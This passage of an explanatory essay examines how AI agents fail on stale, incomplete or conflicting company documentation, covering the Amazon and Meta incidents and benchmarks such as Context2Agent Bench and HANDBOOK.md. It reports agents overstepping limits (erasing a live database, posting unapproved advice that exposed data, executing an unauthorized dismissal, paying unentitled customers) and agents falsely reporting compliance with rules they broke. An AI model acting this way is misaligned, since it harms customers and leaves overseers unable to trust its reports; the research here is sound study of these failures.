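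Amazon did not identify the page or say how old it was, what the advice was, or what the engineer did with it. It also did not say which tool was involved, which outage followed, or whether the tool showed the engineer its source. The kind of tool is slightly uncertain because Amazon's post now has the words "AI tool", but Roytburg (2026), in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*, a Fortune article, quotes the passage with the word "agent".

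The word "inferred" leaves open what went wrong. The tool may have repeated an instruction on the page that used to be correct, or drawn a conclusion that the page never stated. Wharton's commentary *Governing AI Agents* calls the error a "wiki hallucination", which assumes that the tool misread the page. But a model that accurately reports an outdated page is not hallucinating, and a stronger model could easily make the same mistake.

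The best-known outage happened on March 5, when customers could not check out, see prices or open their accounts for about six hours. Amazon blamed a faulty software deployment. No published evidence connects that outage to the wiki, although the headline of Roytburg's article blames the wiki for the site's crashes in general terms.

### The dispute over AI's role

The Financial Times' *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages* gave a more worrying account, based on a briefing note for the March 10 meeting. In the note, Amazon described a "trend of incidents" in recent months with a "high blast radius", meaning they had wide effects. It listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors and mentioned new uses of generative AI for which safeguards were "not yet fully established".

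Roytburg adds, citing the Financial Times, that the site had four high-severity incidents in one week and that the trend went back to the third quarter of the previous year. Somebody deleted the document's reference to generative AI before the meeting, and the newspaper had seen both versions.

Amazon called the coverage inaccurate and said the Financial Times had corrected some of its initial assertions. According to the company, none of the incidents involved AI-written code, and only one involved an AI tool. Amazon said that incident was caused by a user error "unrelated to AI", and that its systems had allowed the error to have a "broader impact than it should have".

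These accounts are partly about different things. The briefing note covered several months, while Amazon's reply covered the outages of a single week. A change can also be AI-assisted without containing any AI-written code, as when an engineer types a command on an AI tool's advice. The deletion could mean that Amazon found the claim wrong, or merely embarrassing.

Amazon's claim that the cause was unrelated to AI is hard to accept, because by its own account an AI tool gave the engineer the wrong advice. It is fairer to say that the advice prompted the mistake, and weak limits on what one mistake could affect made it serious. Those weak limits would have been dangerous even if the advice had come from a colleague.

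The two sides also disagree about what changed afterwards. The Financial Times reported that junior and mid-level engineers would need a senior colleague to sign off AI-assisted changes. *'Proceed with caution'* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that Amazon denied this, but the Wharton commentary repeats the claim as fact. NDTV, citing a Business Insider report on internal documents, describes a 90-day "code safety reset" covering 335 critical systems, during which engineers must get two reviews before deploying a change. Amazon's denial was specifically about new approval requirements for engineers who work with AI tools, so the denial and NDTV's account could both be true if the two reviews applied to everyone who changed those systems.

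### Why the engineer may have trusted the advice

The engineer was the human check on the AI tool but did not catch the error. Amazon has not explained why. The most likely reason is that the engineer saw a confidently worded answer but not the age of the page it came from or any independent source for it.

The real advice is unknown, so this example is invented. A wiki page from 2023 tells staff that they can safely empty a store of saved prices during the day because a backup will take over, but the team that ran the backup removed it last year. An engineer who opened the page would see the date of its last edit, and perhaps the name of an author who has since left or a diagram of a retired system. An AI tool might reduce all this to "Yes, you can empty it, because the backup will take over," which gives no sign of the page's age.

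As with the old Fogbank records, the answer would match its source, so a link to the page would help only if the engineer noticed the date. The engineer could check the answer independently by asking the team that ran the backup or by sending the backup a test request. Emptying one small store first would be even better, because it would limit the damage if the advice were wrong.

People may also check less as they get used to AI tools. An anonymous Amazon engineer, talking about code, told Nolan (2026) of Fortune that "people are becoming so reliant on AI that essentially they stop reviewing." This is one person's opinion, but the main case in Nolan's article, *An AI agent destroyed this coder’s entire database*, is better documented. Alexey Grigorev, an engineer, let Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code update a website. A setup mistake on his new laptop caused the automation to mistake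 real systems for ones it could delete, and it erased the live site, including a database with years of course data. Grigorev recovered the data with help from Amazon's support staff. He wrote that he had "over-relied" on the agent and had removed safety checks by letting it carry out the changes from start to finish.

In Grigorev's case, unlike the retail outage, the agent acted by itself. But both depended on outdated information about a computer system, and in both the person could have found this out by looking at the system directly. An engineer who checks every answer loses much of the time that an AI tool is meant to save. It makes more sense to decide what to check based on what a wrong answer would break, so a command that affects the whole shop deserves a test even when the advice sounds routine.

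### The Meta incident

In the same month, The Information reported that an AI agent's advice had led to a security alert at Meta. The reporter had seen internal messages and an incident report. An employee had posted a technical question on an internal forum, and a software engineer used an in-house agent to analyze it. The agent then posted its answer on the forum without the engineer's approval.

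The Guardian article *Meta AI agent’s instruction causes large sensitive data leak to employees* (Down, 2026) reports that the employee who had asked the question followed the advice. For two hours, Meta engineers could see a large amount of sensitive company and user data they had no permission to see. Meta confirmed the incident, said that "no user data was mishandled", and pointed out that a human could also give bad advice.

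Most other accounts, including ITPro's *Meta engineer trusted advice from an AI agent*, draw on The Information and so add little independent confirmation. Details have also changed between accounts. The Information described the agent as an in-house tool similar to OpenClaw, a popular AI assistant, but the OECD's *Meta AI Agent Causes Unauthorized Data Exposure in Sev 1 Security Incident* (2026), a database entry with an AI-generated summary, refers to "Meta's OpenClaw". Meta's own confirmation is therefore the best evidence for the main facts.

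Nobody has reported that the Meta agent used an outdated page, so the incident is not evidence about stale documents. But it resembles the Amazon case in its last step, where an employee acted on an agent's advice and changed a live system. Meta has said that the employee knew the reply came from a bot, partly because a footer identified it. The footer evidently did not prompt enough checking, and such a label doesn't help a reader judge whether an answer is right.

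The Meta case also lacked a review step. The agent posted its answer directly, in a place where employees expect help from colleagues. If the engineer who started the agent had read the answer first, they might have spotted the problem before anybody else saw it.

Meta's comparison with human advice is reasonable up to a point, since Joan's colleagues at the personnel hotline must sometimes have given each other wrong answers. But a colleague who last worked on a system two years ago will often say so, and can remember what happened the last time someone tried the same thing. Jamieson O'Reilly, a security specialist whom Down interviewed, said an experienced engineer has a sense of "what matters, what breaks at 2am", which an agent lacks unless somebody writes it into the prompt. He had no inside knowledge of the incident, so this is an informed guess about its cause. Unlike a colleague,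 an agent can also give hundreds of employees the same wrong answer in a day.

### How often software documentation is out of date

Amazon's wiki is private, and no one seems to have published measurements of how quickly such wikis go out of date. Public software projects are easier to study because their documents, code and complete history of changes are open.

In *Detecting Outdated Code Element References in Software Repository Documentation*, Tan, Wagner and Treude (2022) looked for one clear sign of decay, documents that mention code that no longer exists. Their program collected the names of functions, variables and other code elements from each project's wiki and README, the introductory page. It then searched for each name in two versions of the code, the one from the document's last update and the current one. If a name appeared in the old version but not the current one, the program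 marked the reference as outdated.

In Google's logging library, for example, a developer renamed a setting in June 2018, but the installation page on the wiki kept the old name. The project's maintainer deleted the page after the researchers reported it.

They ran the program on the 1,000 most popular projects on GitHub, a site where developers share code, and on more than 2,000 projects published by Google:

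| | Popular projects | Google's projects |
|---|---|---|
| Outdated references | 3.9% | 2.7% |
| Documents with at least one | 19.2% | 9.7% |
| Projects with at least one | 28.9% | 5.4% |
| Average time outdated so far | 4.7 years | 4.2 years |

At some point in their history, 82.3% of the popular projects had contained an outdated reference. The averages of more than four years cover only references that were still wrong when the researchers looked. Other errors had already been fixed, some of them quickly, so a typical error probably lasts much less time than that.

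The method misses many errors. If a function's behavior changes but its name doesn't, the document becomes wrong and the program doesn't detect it. The outdated advice at Amazon could well have been this kind of error. The program also raises false alarms, for example when a project's change log correctly mentions something that developers have removed. Tan and colleagues reported suspected errors to 15 of Google's projects. Four responded positively, four said the reports were mistaken, and seven had not replied. A later article, *Wait, wasn't that code here before?* (2023), describes a version of the program that lets developers list names to ignore.

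Documents become outdated without any signal. When a developer deletes a function that other code still needs, a program fails and somebody notices, but a wiki page that describes the deleted function can mislead readers for years before one of them complains.

### What happens to pages that nobody reviews

A small calculation shows how quickly this could matter for an agent that relies on several pages at once. Let *p* be the chance that a correct page becomes wrong in any given month. If nobody reviews the page, the chance that it is still right after *t* months is

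(1 − *p*)^*t*

With *p* at 5%, this comes to 0.95¹², or 54%, after a year. Now suppose an answer needs three such pages and they go wrong independently of one another. All three are still right with a probability of 0.54³, or 16%. The result depends heavily on *p*:

| Monthly chance of becoming wrong | One page still right after a year | Three pages all still right |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 89% | 70% |
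| 5% | 54% | 16% |
| 10% | 28% | 2% |

The 5% monthly rate is an illustration, and Tan and colleagues' figures do not provide a replacement. Pages about a company's holidays probably change far more slowly, and pages about a system that engineers rebuild every few months may change faster.

Independence is also a strong assumption. Pages about the same system tend to go wrong together when a team replaces that system. If the three pages always went wrong at the same moment, they would all be right 54% of the time, so the true figure for related pages is between 16% and 54%. However, pages that go wrong together also agree with one another, so an agent that compared them would find no conflict to report.

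A page with an error can still give the right answer to most questions. In the popular projects, 19.2% of documents had at least one outdated reference, but only 3.9% of references were outdated. So the calculation is closer to the chance that an agent's sources contain an error than to the chance that its answer is wrong.

Regular review makes pages considerably more reliable. If somebody checked and corrected every page every three months, each page would be right at least 86% of the time, and three independent pages would all be right at the same time at least 63% of the time. Most institutions don't have the staff for this, which is one reason some people propose giving pages owners and review dates.

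### Instruction files for coding agents

Software developers now write some documentation for agents. Files such as AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md tell a coding agent how to build a project, run its tests and follow its conventions. More than 60,000 public projects have one. An agent has to search for a wiki page, but tools such as Claude Code load the instruction file automatically at the start of every session, so the agent reads any outdated line in it every time.

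Two studies compared agents with and without these files. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested four agents on 138 tasks from 12 projects whose developers had written such a file, and on 300 tasks from popular projects that had none. Each agent tried the tasks without a file and with one generated by an AI model. For the 138 tasks, each agent also tried using the developers' own file.

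The developers' files raised the success rate by 2.4% on average, which could easily be chance (p = 0.21). The AI-written files lowered it slightly and increased the cost by 20% to 23%, because the agents did more testing and searching. Project overviews, which model companies recommend, did not help the agents find the relevant code sooner.

The agents followed the instructions. They used a tool called uv 1.6 times per task on average when the file mentioned it, and fewer than 0.01 times when it did not. For tools specific to one project, the figures were 2.5 and less than 0.05. This is useful while the file is correct, but it suggests that an agent would also tend to follow an outdated instruction.

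Khatri's *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026) found much the same in 288 runs with two newer agents. Claude Code solved 53.3% of its tasks without the file and 55.6% with it. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, solved 58.8% without it and 56.9% with it. In the narrowly failed runs that Khatri examined, the agents had usually made programming mistakes that no fact in the file would have prevented. The study had at most 17 tasks per agent, so it could have missed a fairly large effect.

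Khatri did find one helpful instruction, a warning in the file for a project called opshin that the full set of tests took more than 20 minutes. With the warning, Claude Code ran the full set 2.44 times per attempt instead of 3.67, and the average attempt took 2,066 seconds instead of 2,689. The result comes from five tasks, but it is a plausible example of what such files are good for. An agent would find it hard to learn from the code how long the tests take, and would otherwise find out by waiting. If a developer later made the tests fast without updating the warning, it would discourage the agent from running checks that now take almost no time.

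*When Instruction Files Go Stale* (2026) points out that both studies used files the researchers presumed to be correct. It describes an outdated instruction that remained through two later edits to its file. A recent "last edited" date therefore does not show that anyone checked the whole file, just as the date on a hospital note does not show that a doctor checked the medication list. Other controlled tests, including *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (2026), have examined what agents do when the file conflicts with the code.

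*Codified Context* (2026), an account of building a large program with agents, reports at least two occasions when outdated documents led agents to write code that conflicted with recent changes. The code looked correct, and the errors appeared only in testing. Both times, the developer caught the problem in the same session but had to work out the cause by hand. The outcome was milder than an outage, mainly because the code was tested before it reached any user.

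Correct files seem to add little to an agent's success, so developers have good reason to keep them short. An agent can read the project's folders and functions directly from the code, and a description of them in the file is a second copy that can go out of date. The evidence comes mostly from public projects in Python, a language that models handle well. Written instructions may help more with a company's private systems, which are less familiar to a model.

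### Agents that look for outdated pages

OpenAI has used agents to maintain documents as well as read them. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026), by an OpenAI engineer, describes a product of about a million lines of code, all written by Codex. The team first tried one large AGENTS.md file, but it became "a graveyard of stale rules", and the agents could not tell which rules still applied.

The team replaced it with a file of roughly 100 lines that serves as a table of contents for a folder of more detailed documents. Automatic checks test whether those documents are up to date and correctly linked. A "doc-gardening" agent also regularly looks for documents that no longer match the code's behavior and proposes corrections. When a written rule is not enough, the team turns it into a program that checks the code.

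That last step seems especially useful. An agent may follow an outdated written rule without anyone noticing, but an outdated automatic check is likely to reject work that is fine, and somebody will then look into it.

Lopopolo gives no figures for how many outdated pages the agent finds, how many it misses, or how often its corrections are wrong. OpenAI sells Codex, so it has an interest in showing that Codex works well. The project was only five months old and had three to seven engineers, so it had accumulated far less outdated material than a company of Amazon's size and age. *Codified Context* describes a simpler tool that needs no language model. The tool keeps a list of which documents describe which parts of the code, and warns the agent at the start of a session if a part has changed but its document has not.

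Automatic corrections can also cause harm. In one report that Google's developers rejected, a setting had disappeared from the code, but its documentation was still useful to people who had several versions of Python installed. An agent that deleted the passage would have removed correct advice. A mismatch can also mean that the document is right and the code has a bug, and then rewriting the document would hide the bug. OpenAI's team does not require a human to review changes, which is reasonable for a young product that is easy to repair. But on a wiki that engineers consult before changing a shop with millions of customers, someone from the team that runs the system should approve each correction.

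These tools work because they can compare the document with the code. An agent could likewise check some of Amazon's wiki pages, such as one listing which servers hold the prices, against the company's live systems. But to check a page that says which changes are safe on a busy day, the agent would have to ask engineers who have made such changes or find records of the results.

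## Testing agents on incomplete, conflicting and changing company rules

Amazon never published the wiki page behind its outage, so outsiders cannot tell how much the page contributed. In a simulated company, researchers know every rule, decide which documents state it, and can change it. *Context2Agent Bench* (Devanathan, E and colleagues, 2026) uses simulated companies to test AI agents on customer support. One agent reads a company's documents and builds a second agent to answer customers, then has to update it when the company changes its policies. Missing rules did more damage than clearly marked contradictions, and the support agents often broke rules they had been given.

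### How the test works

The first agent, the builder, receives the company's documents and staff chats, a description of the ticketing software, and a few practice tickets. It writes the support agent's instructions and tools, and saves any notes or search index the support agent will need. The researchers then remove the original folder, so the support agent has only what the builder saved.

A simulated customer sends the agent up to five messages and reveals some details only if the agent asks. Customers behave in 14 different ways. Some answer plainly, while others demand a manager or get a detail wrong and correct it later. A program then inspects the ticketing system and passes the ticket only if the agent chose the right team, paid the right amount and changed nothing else.

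Many tickets come in pairs with the same opening message but different correct outcomes, so an agent that always guesses the same answer fails at least one ticket in each pair. To check that the tickets were fair, the researchers ran a scripted program that followed the rules, and it resolved all of them. Human reviewers also confirmed that each ticket had a single correct outcome.

| | Redwood Inference | Skyway Air | Altered Redwood documents |
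|---|---|---|---|
| Business | Runs AI models for other firms | Airline | Same as Redwood |
| Documents and chats | 26, growing to 79 | 10,398, growing to 10,684 | 22 to 60 in each version |
| Rules | 20, growing to 51 | 21, growing to 32 | 17 |
| Test tickets | 290 | 311 | 67 |
| Stages | First build and five updates | First build and five updates | One build for each of five versions |

In total, 668 tickets produced 15,571 conversations. Seven models served as builders, including Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Carbon. Every support agent ran on the same model, GPT-5.6 Sol, so differences between the agents should reflect what the builders made.

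### Five versions of the same documents

To find out which faults in documents matter most, the researchers rewrote Redwood's documents in five ways and had each builder start afresh with each version:

| Version | Change to the documents |
|---|---|
| Complete | Every rule stated clearly |
| Fragmented | Rules split word for word across related pages |
| Incomplete | Decisive clauses deleted from two rules |
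| Conflicting | Dated drafts and archived pages added that contradict current rules |
| Noisy | Relevant pages mixed with unrelated company documents |

The tickets stayed the same, and all the customers were cooperative. The incomplete version lowered the builders' pass rates by a median of 15 percentage points compared with the complete one. Splitting the rules did far less harm. Conflicting and noisy documents barely changed accuracy, but noise could raise costs. GPT-6.1 Sol's agent, which included 43 noisy pages in every prompt, cost four times as much per ticket as Claude Sonnet 5.5's.

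Each builder worked through each version only once, so small differences could be chance. The 15-point loss is too large to be chance and fits the results on individual tickets too closely. It amounts to about ten of the 67 tickets, and exactly ten tickets depended on one deleted clause. A company with a gap in a rule that customers rarely ask about would lose much less, so the 15 points are not a general estimate of the effect of a gap in the rules.

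### A missing rule about audit logs

The deleted clause was about audit logs, the records of who did what in a customer's account. In the complete documents, requests to export them go to one of three teams, depending on how Redwood runs the customer's service. Requests from "hosted" customers, for example, go to a team named Eng Platform. In the incomplete version, the procedure listed the owners as "pending platform ownership update". The agent should have left the team field alone or passed the ticket to a person.

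Only 8 of 70 attempts passed. In 57, the agent sent the ticket to Eng Platform, and in 17 of those it also told the customer that the platform team had the request. According to the paper's main text, agents from six of the seven builders failed every such ticket. By the attempt counts in its appendix, agents from only five builders did, because Gemini 4 Carbon passed six times and GPT-6.1 Sol passed twice.

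The paper also gives two explanations of where the team's name came from. According to the main text, it appeared only in a note marked as no longer applicable. In the appendix, it comes from a page listing whom to call during an outage, which the builders matched to a list of teams in the ticketing software. If the appendix is right, removing the note would not have prevented the mistake.

The builders had guessed before any customer wrote in. All seven put a line about audit-log routing into their agents, where it looked like any other company rule. A supervisor who compared an agent's action with its notes would have found that they agreed. The guess would have been right for Hosted customers under the deleted rule, so a few spot checks might have seemed to confirm it. Each builder could have avoided this by marking the line as its own inference and asking Redwood who owned the exports.

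Even the eight passes weren't signs of good judgment. The agents had put off choosing a team until they had collected the customer's details, and Carbon's notes contained the same guess as the others.

Other tests also suggest that agents are bad at recognizing when not to act. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on 263 pairs of tasks. The tasks in each pair differed in one detail, which made acting right in one and wrong in the other. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, handled both tasks correctly in 59.5% of pairs. Some agents noticed the problem too late, for instance after cancelling a customer's flight for which there was no suitable replacement.

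How well agents completed tasks had little to do with whether they stopped when they should. *MMEnterprise-Bench*, the test with conflicting records from invented workplaces, shows the same pattern. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest overall score, but Qwen3.5-9B, a much smaller open model, was better at identifying questions that the records could not answer. Every Redwood support agent ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, and another model might have been slower to send the tickets off. But its notes would still have contained the builder's guess, and builders from five companies had all made one.

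### Contradictions and old versions

The good results with conflicting documents depended on Redwood's collection being small enough for the builders to read every page, and on the contradictory pages having dates or labels such as "draft" and "archived". Most builders discarded the old pages. The kitchen chain's March refund page had no such label, and Devanathan and colleagues acknowledge that real company records often contain unmarked contradictions.

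*StaleBench* (Murshed, 2026) gives an idea of how much the dates matter, using 892 facts that have changed over time, such as which team an athlete plays for. Murshed compared a memory that kept every version of a fact with one that applied a retention policy. A search returned the same top result from both, but when the results had no dates, accuracy differed by 29.5 points for one model and 65.6 for another, presumably because of the older versions further down the list. Models also don't reliably notice contradictions. In *EnterpriseRAG* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 2025 model, recognized 42.3% of the conflicts between the passages it received.

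Old versions seem to have caused more trouble at Skyway Air, which has 10,000 documents. An agent that held all the rules a ticket required passed about seven times in ten, but about one time in three when it also held six or more outdated versions.

This is a correlation, and six shouldn't be treated as a threshold. A ticket that involves many rules is harder anyway, and more of its rules can go out of date. Holding a few old versions of rules often did no harm. On one hotel-refund ticket, agents that held three or four old versions passed all 14 attempts. On two tickets the researchers followed through every stage, compensation rose from $150 to $175, and no agent paid the old amount in 288 attempts after the change.

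It still makes sense to keep superseded rules away from an agent that needs only the current ones. The company may want the old rules for later inquiries, so it should move them elsewhere rather than destroy them.

### Six designs for the airline's agent

The Skyway agent could give its model at most about 48,000 characters of text per call, far less than the airline's documents contained. The researchers therefore prescribed six ways of storing and finding the rules, and six builders made an agent of each kind.

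Two designs kept the original documents. Three had the builder rewrite them, either as linked notes or as modular instructions. The sixth extracted facts and the links between them into a knowledge graph, which the agent could query. Agents found material in the documents or notes either by using a combined keyword and similarity index or by browsing the files.

These are the pass rates, pooled across the builders:

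| Design | New rules | Unchanged rules | Changed rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge graph | 59% | 53% | 55% |
| Rewritten notes, browsing | 57% | 56% | 51% |
| Rewritten instructions, no search | 57% | 54% | 51% |
| Original documents, browsing | 56% | 52% | 45% |
| Rewritten notes, index | 49% | 45% | 46% |
| Original documents, index | 47% | 41% | 34% |

Browsing beat the index by 9 to 10 points overall, both with original documents and with notes. An index returns separate passages, which may be missing the heading or the word "draft" at the top of the page. This is how the kitchen chain's agent could find the 30-day limit without its exception. An agent that browses can see how a page is organized and whether it is still in force before reading the relevant part. Companies often start by building a search index, but this result suggests they should at least try browsing first.

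Rewriting helped most when rules changed. Agents with the original documents did 11 to 13 points worse on changed rules than on new ones, while the other designs did 3 to 7 points worse. But new and changed rules were tested with different tickets, which may not be equally hard. Rewriting still has an advantage when unchanged rules are the baseline, but a smaller one. The two designs with original documents each lost 7 points, and the others ranged from a loss of 5 to a gain of 2.

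In one ticket, a passenger's vegetarian meal was missing and her flight arrived more than four hours late. At the third update, Skyway owed her $50 for the meal and $175 for the delay. An agent built by Claude Opus 5.5 searched an index of the original documents, found an outdated page called "Disruption Compensation - Phase 2", and paid $200 for the delay. Opus 5.5 also built an agent that used indexed notes, and it passed this ticket at all six stages.

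The builder of a rewritten collection may leave out a rule or add a guess, as every builder did at Redwood. Agents that browsed the original documents almost never lacked a rule. But even when they had the necessary rule, they made a mistake on about four tickets in ten, compared with one in four for agents with rewritten instructions. Piecing a policy together from many searches gave them more chances to misread an exception or forget a question.

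An agent working from notes also cost less than half as much per ticket as one working from the original documents. After about 80 tickets, the savings covered the extra cost of building and updating the notes.

Updates sometimes failed for simple reasons. At Redwood's first update, Claude Sonnet 5.5 looked for changes by sorting documents by modification date. It missed dozens of newly added pages, and its pass rate dropped sharply. At Skyway, a builder's later results mostly stayed close to those of its first build because each update changed only a few rules. If a company can do only one thorough human review of such an agent, the best time is probably at the first build.

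### Breaking a rule the agent already has

In most of the failed checks in *Context2Agent Bench*, the support agent had the relevant rule. Even when agents had every rule they needed, they failed about four in ten Skyway tickets.

The researchers' method of assigning blame probably exaggerates this somewhat. They blame the builder only if the agent lacks a rule or breaks the technical specification, and the support agent for nearly everything else. The 61 wrongly routed audit-log tickets therefore count against the support agents, even though the builders had written the guess. The researchers also used a language model to judge which rules an agent had, although it had to quote the agent's files as proof.

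But the right decision is fairly clear in some of the tickets. In one, a customer whose flight Skyway had cancelled five days in advance asked for compensation and added, "Please skip the usual steps and just process it." The airline owed compensation only if it gave less than 72 hours' notice. Agents paid in 27 of 36 attempts, including 23 of the 31 in which they had the rule. One agent that refused had calculated that Skyway gave 119 hours' notice.

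The agents were much better at resisting obvious manipulation. Another customer's message included a fake system command to issue a $500 credit, and no agent issued it in 144 attempts. This is probably because the model's training covers fake commands more thoroughly than polite requests from customers who are not entitled to what they want.

Agents also acted before they had the facts. In one ticket, a customer first said that two passengers had flown on a delayed flight and was going to correct this to one. Agents failed all 144 attempts at this ticket. They issued a credit in 128 conversations, 123 of which ended before the customer could correct the number. A human clerk might also have believed the first figure, but asking the customer to confirm it before issuing the credit would have taken one extra message.

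The agents' pass rate was 66% with plain, cooperative customers and less than half that with customers who corrected themselves. Each ticket had only one type of customer, so differences between the tickets may explain part of the gap.

Long handbooks cause similar problems in office work. *HANDBOOK.md* (Panavas, Minus and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 65 tasks in fictional companies, each with a handbook of 20 to 124 pages. Claude Fable 5, the best model in July 2026, met every requirement in 36.2% of attempts. The leading models' scores roughly doubled when the researchers allowed one missed requirement, but that requirement was often an approval or a safeguard.

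In one task, the handbook allowed only two named people to authorize an involuntary dismissal. A vice president who was not one of them e-mailed an order to dismiss an employee that day. GPT-5.5 carried out the order in every attempt the researchers examined. In one attempt, it searched for written authorization from the two people, noted that there was none, and went ahead anyway.

After most failures, the agent confidently reported that it had followed the handbook, often citing the sections it had broken. A supervisor who reads only these reports will learn very little about compliance. Checking the calendar, payment or e-mail itself takes longer but is much more informative.

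Some agents broke rules they had read. In *BABA-Bench* (2026), agents acting for patients read the consent instructions in 76% of runs but still often broke them, for example by scheduling care without the patient's permission. *Progressive Skill Discovery as Access Control for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) describes a customer whose service had failed. The policy was to offer a free extension, then a credit if the customer declined. Almost every agent retrieved this policy, but agents recorded the credit step in only 14 to 20 of 30 attempts, depending on the design.

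Qin and Zhao (2026) tried to measure the gap directly in *R2A-Sales*. They asked eight models, mostly small or old, to apply a sales rule in a single question, then put the models in a sales conversation where the same rule applied. The models followed the rule in 90% to 99% of the questions but only 3% to 17% of the conversations.

Qin and Zhao describe that gap as an upper bound. To pass a conversation, an agent also had to bring it to a safe conclusion within six turns, and they had not shown that this was possible in every scenario. But that requirement does not easily explain one of their examples, in which GPT-5 mini applied a pricing rule correctly when answering the question, then kept selling to a customer who had asked it to stop.

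Companies should test an agent on complete tasks in a copy of their systems, with customers who change their minds and ask for exceptions. A quiz about company policy is a poor test of whether the agent is ready to work.

### Rules, customers and money at a payments company

Support tickets are short, and a mistake usually affects only one customer. *BizAgentBench* (Zhao, Tong and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on longer jobs based on the procedures of a large payments company. Its 50 tasks involve paying suppliers, reconciling accounts and meeting deadlines. The agent can consult 789 documents, some of them outdated or written for other products, and has to find the right tools among 601.

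A program checks whether the agent achieved the customer's goal and followed the rules along the way. In one task, the customer had $60 in an account and had to keep at least $20 there throughout. The agent paid a $60 bill at once, which emptied the account. A refund and an adjustment later brought in $68.66, and after a second payment of $40 the balance was $28.66. The final balance was above the minimum, but the task counted as failed because the agent had broken the rule earlier.

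These are some of the results:

| Model | Achieved the goal | Also followed every rule |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 64.0% | 64.0% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 64.7% | 61.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 46.7% | 43.3% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 42.0% | 32.7% |

The leading models rarely reached the goal by breaking a rule. They failed mainly by not finishing the job. This is less alarming than the results from *HANDBOOK.md*, but the two tests are not directly comparable. Many of the handbook tasks required the agent to refuse or stop, and an agent that gives up halfway through a payment has fewer chances to break a rule.

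GPT-6 Sol succeeded in all three attempts at 40.0% of the tasks. If its successes had been spread randomly across tasks, that figure would have been about 23% (0.613³). It was therefore reliable on some tasks and not on others, which is useful for a company to know when deciding what to delegate. Claude Opus 5 had one attempt per task, so its slight lead over GPT-6 Sol means little.

Zhao and colleagues also gave DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash some of the information that it normally had to find for itself:

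| Information supplied | Tasks completed within the rules |
|---|---|
| None | 43.3% |
| The applicable documents | 50.0% |
| Everything the customer knew | 70.0% |

Giving the agent the right documents raised its score by the equivalent of only about three of the 50 tasks, and part of that gain could be chance. The agent had trouble finding documents. It opened an average of 20 per task, though the reference solutions needed about five. For example, when it searched for rules on matching tax payments, it opened two pages with similar wording about another product. But even with the correct pages, it did not always apply them well.

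The customer's information made a much larger difference. The agent normally had to ask customers for facts such as their spending limits and deadlines. In the last test, the opening request included all of these facts, so the agent did not have to decide what to ask or remember answers from a long conversation, but it still failed 30% of the tasks. The agent here was only one mid-ranking model, and a stronger one may be better at asking questions.

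Joan spent much of her time at the personnel hotline looking things up, which an agent can now do much faster. But she first had to work out what the caller needed. These results suggest that a company with decent documents might gain more by improving the questions its agent asks than by improving its search.

### Ambiguous rules

A test can also mark an agent wrong when the rule is unclear. In *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation*, Cao (2026) looked for such cases in τ²-bench, a widely used test in which agents serve customers of an airline and an online shop. Cao counts a policy passage as a loophole if it is incomplete, ambiguous or contradictory enough that a competent agent could justify more than one action.

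The airline's policy prohibits flight changes on basic economy tickets, but it lets passengers with any ticket change cabins and allows flight changes in the other cabins. It is unclear whether a passenger may upgrade first and then change the flight, because each step is allowed but together they defeat the prohibition. Some agents made both changes and others refused, but the test accepted only one answer.

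Cao found 17 loopholes in the two policies. Seven of the airline's 50 tasks depended on them. Three models attempted every task four times:

| Model | Success on the seven tasks | Success on the other 43 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 32.1% | 64.5% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 42.9% | 48.3% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 35.7% | 40.7% |

GPT-5 was the strongest model on the ordinary tasks, but its performance dropped the most on the seven ambiguous ones. Cao argues that difficulty alone can't explain this, since a stronger model should handle harder tasks better. With so few tasks, that argument is suggestive at best. GPT-5 failed every attempt at three of the seven, which accounts for most of its drop.

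Others later revised the test, and their changes are better evidence. The next version, τ³-bench, changed 29 of the airline tasks, including all seven that Cao had identified, but kept the policy the same. In one revised task the correct answer is now to allow the upgrade followed by the flight change, and in another it is to refuse. If the people who maintain the test treat opposite answers as correct under the same clause, an agent can't be expected to work out the right one from the text.

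The shop's policy had two loopholes, but neither affected any task because the shop's software blocked the doubtful actions.

Real procedures often have such gaps because the people who wrote them were thinking of the usual case. *Why Organizational Rules Fail AI* (2026) gives the example of a rule that staff should show empathy to an upset customer before discussing a solution. The rule doesn't cover a customer who only wants to know the amount of her refund and gets angrier with each expression of sympathy. Experienced employees remember such cases, but an agent has only the rule. In a test described in *PolicyBank* (2026), a shop's written policy lets customers exchange an item only for a "different product option". An agent that follows the policy literally must refuse to replace a faulty item with an identical one that works.

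This excuse doesn't cover most of the failures at Skyway and Redwood. The 72-hour rule was clear, and agents that paid anyway were wrong. The audit-log procedure didn't name the right team, but it described the matter as pending, so sending the ticket to Eng Platform was also a mistake. But an agent that allows the upgrade and then the flight change has made a defensible choice, though asking would have been better.

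Before blaming an agent for an error, a company could give two experienced employees the same rule and facts the agent had and have them decide separately. If they agree with each other but not with the agent, the agent needs fixing. If they disagree with each other, the person responsible for the policy should settle the question and add a sentence to the rule, which will help new employees as much as the agent.

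## Agent memory systems that overwrite or condense past decisions

When a company clarifies a rule, the old version stops applying, but somebody may still need it to judge what happened before the change. Whether an agent can supply the old version depends on how developers designed its memory. Some systems use a language model to condense each document into short facts or notes as they store it. Others keep the full text, and the model picks out what matters when somebody asks a question. Condensing saves space and reduces the computation needed for each answer, but it requires guessing what people will want to know later.

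### A refund rule that changes twice

Suppose the kitchen chain reverses its June decision on September 1 with a memo that restores the 60-day refund period for all purchases. The memo includes the reason for the change, which is that customers had complained, and the name of the director who approved it. A week later, a customer complains that a shop refused to refund her mixer on July 20. She had bought it on June 10, so the refusal was correct at the time.

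A memory system that overwrites old entries keeps only the current refund period, which is 60 days in March, 30 days in June and 60 days again in September. After the September change, it has no record of the 30-day rule, so an agent that relies on it will probably tell the supervisor that the shop assistant made a mistake.

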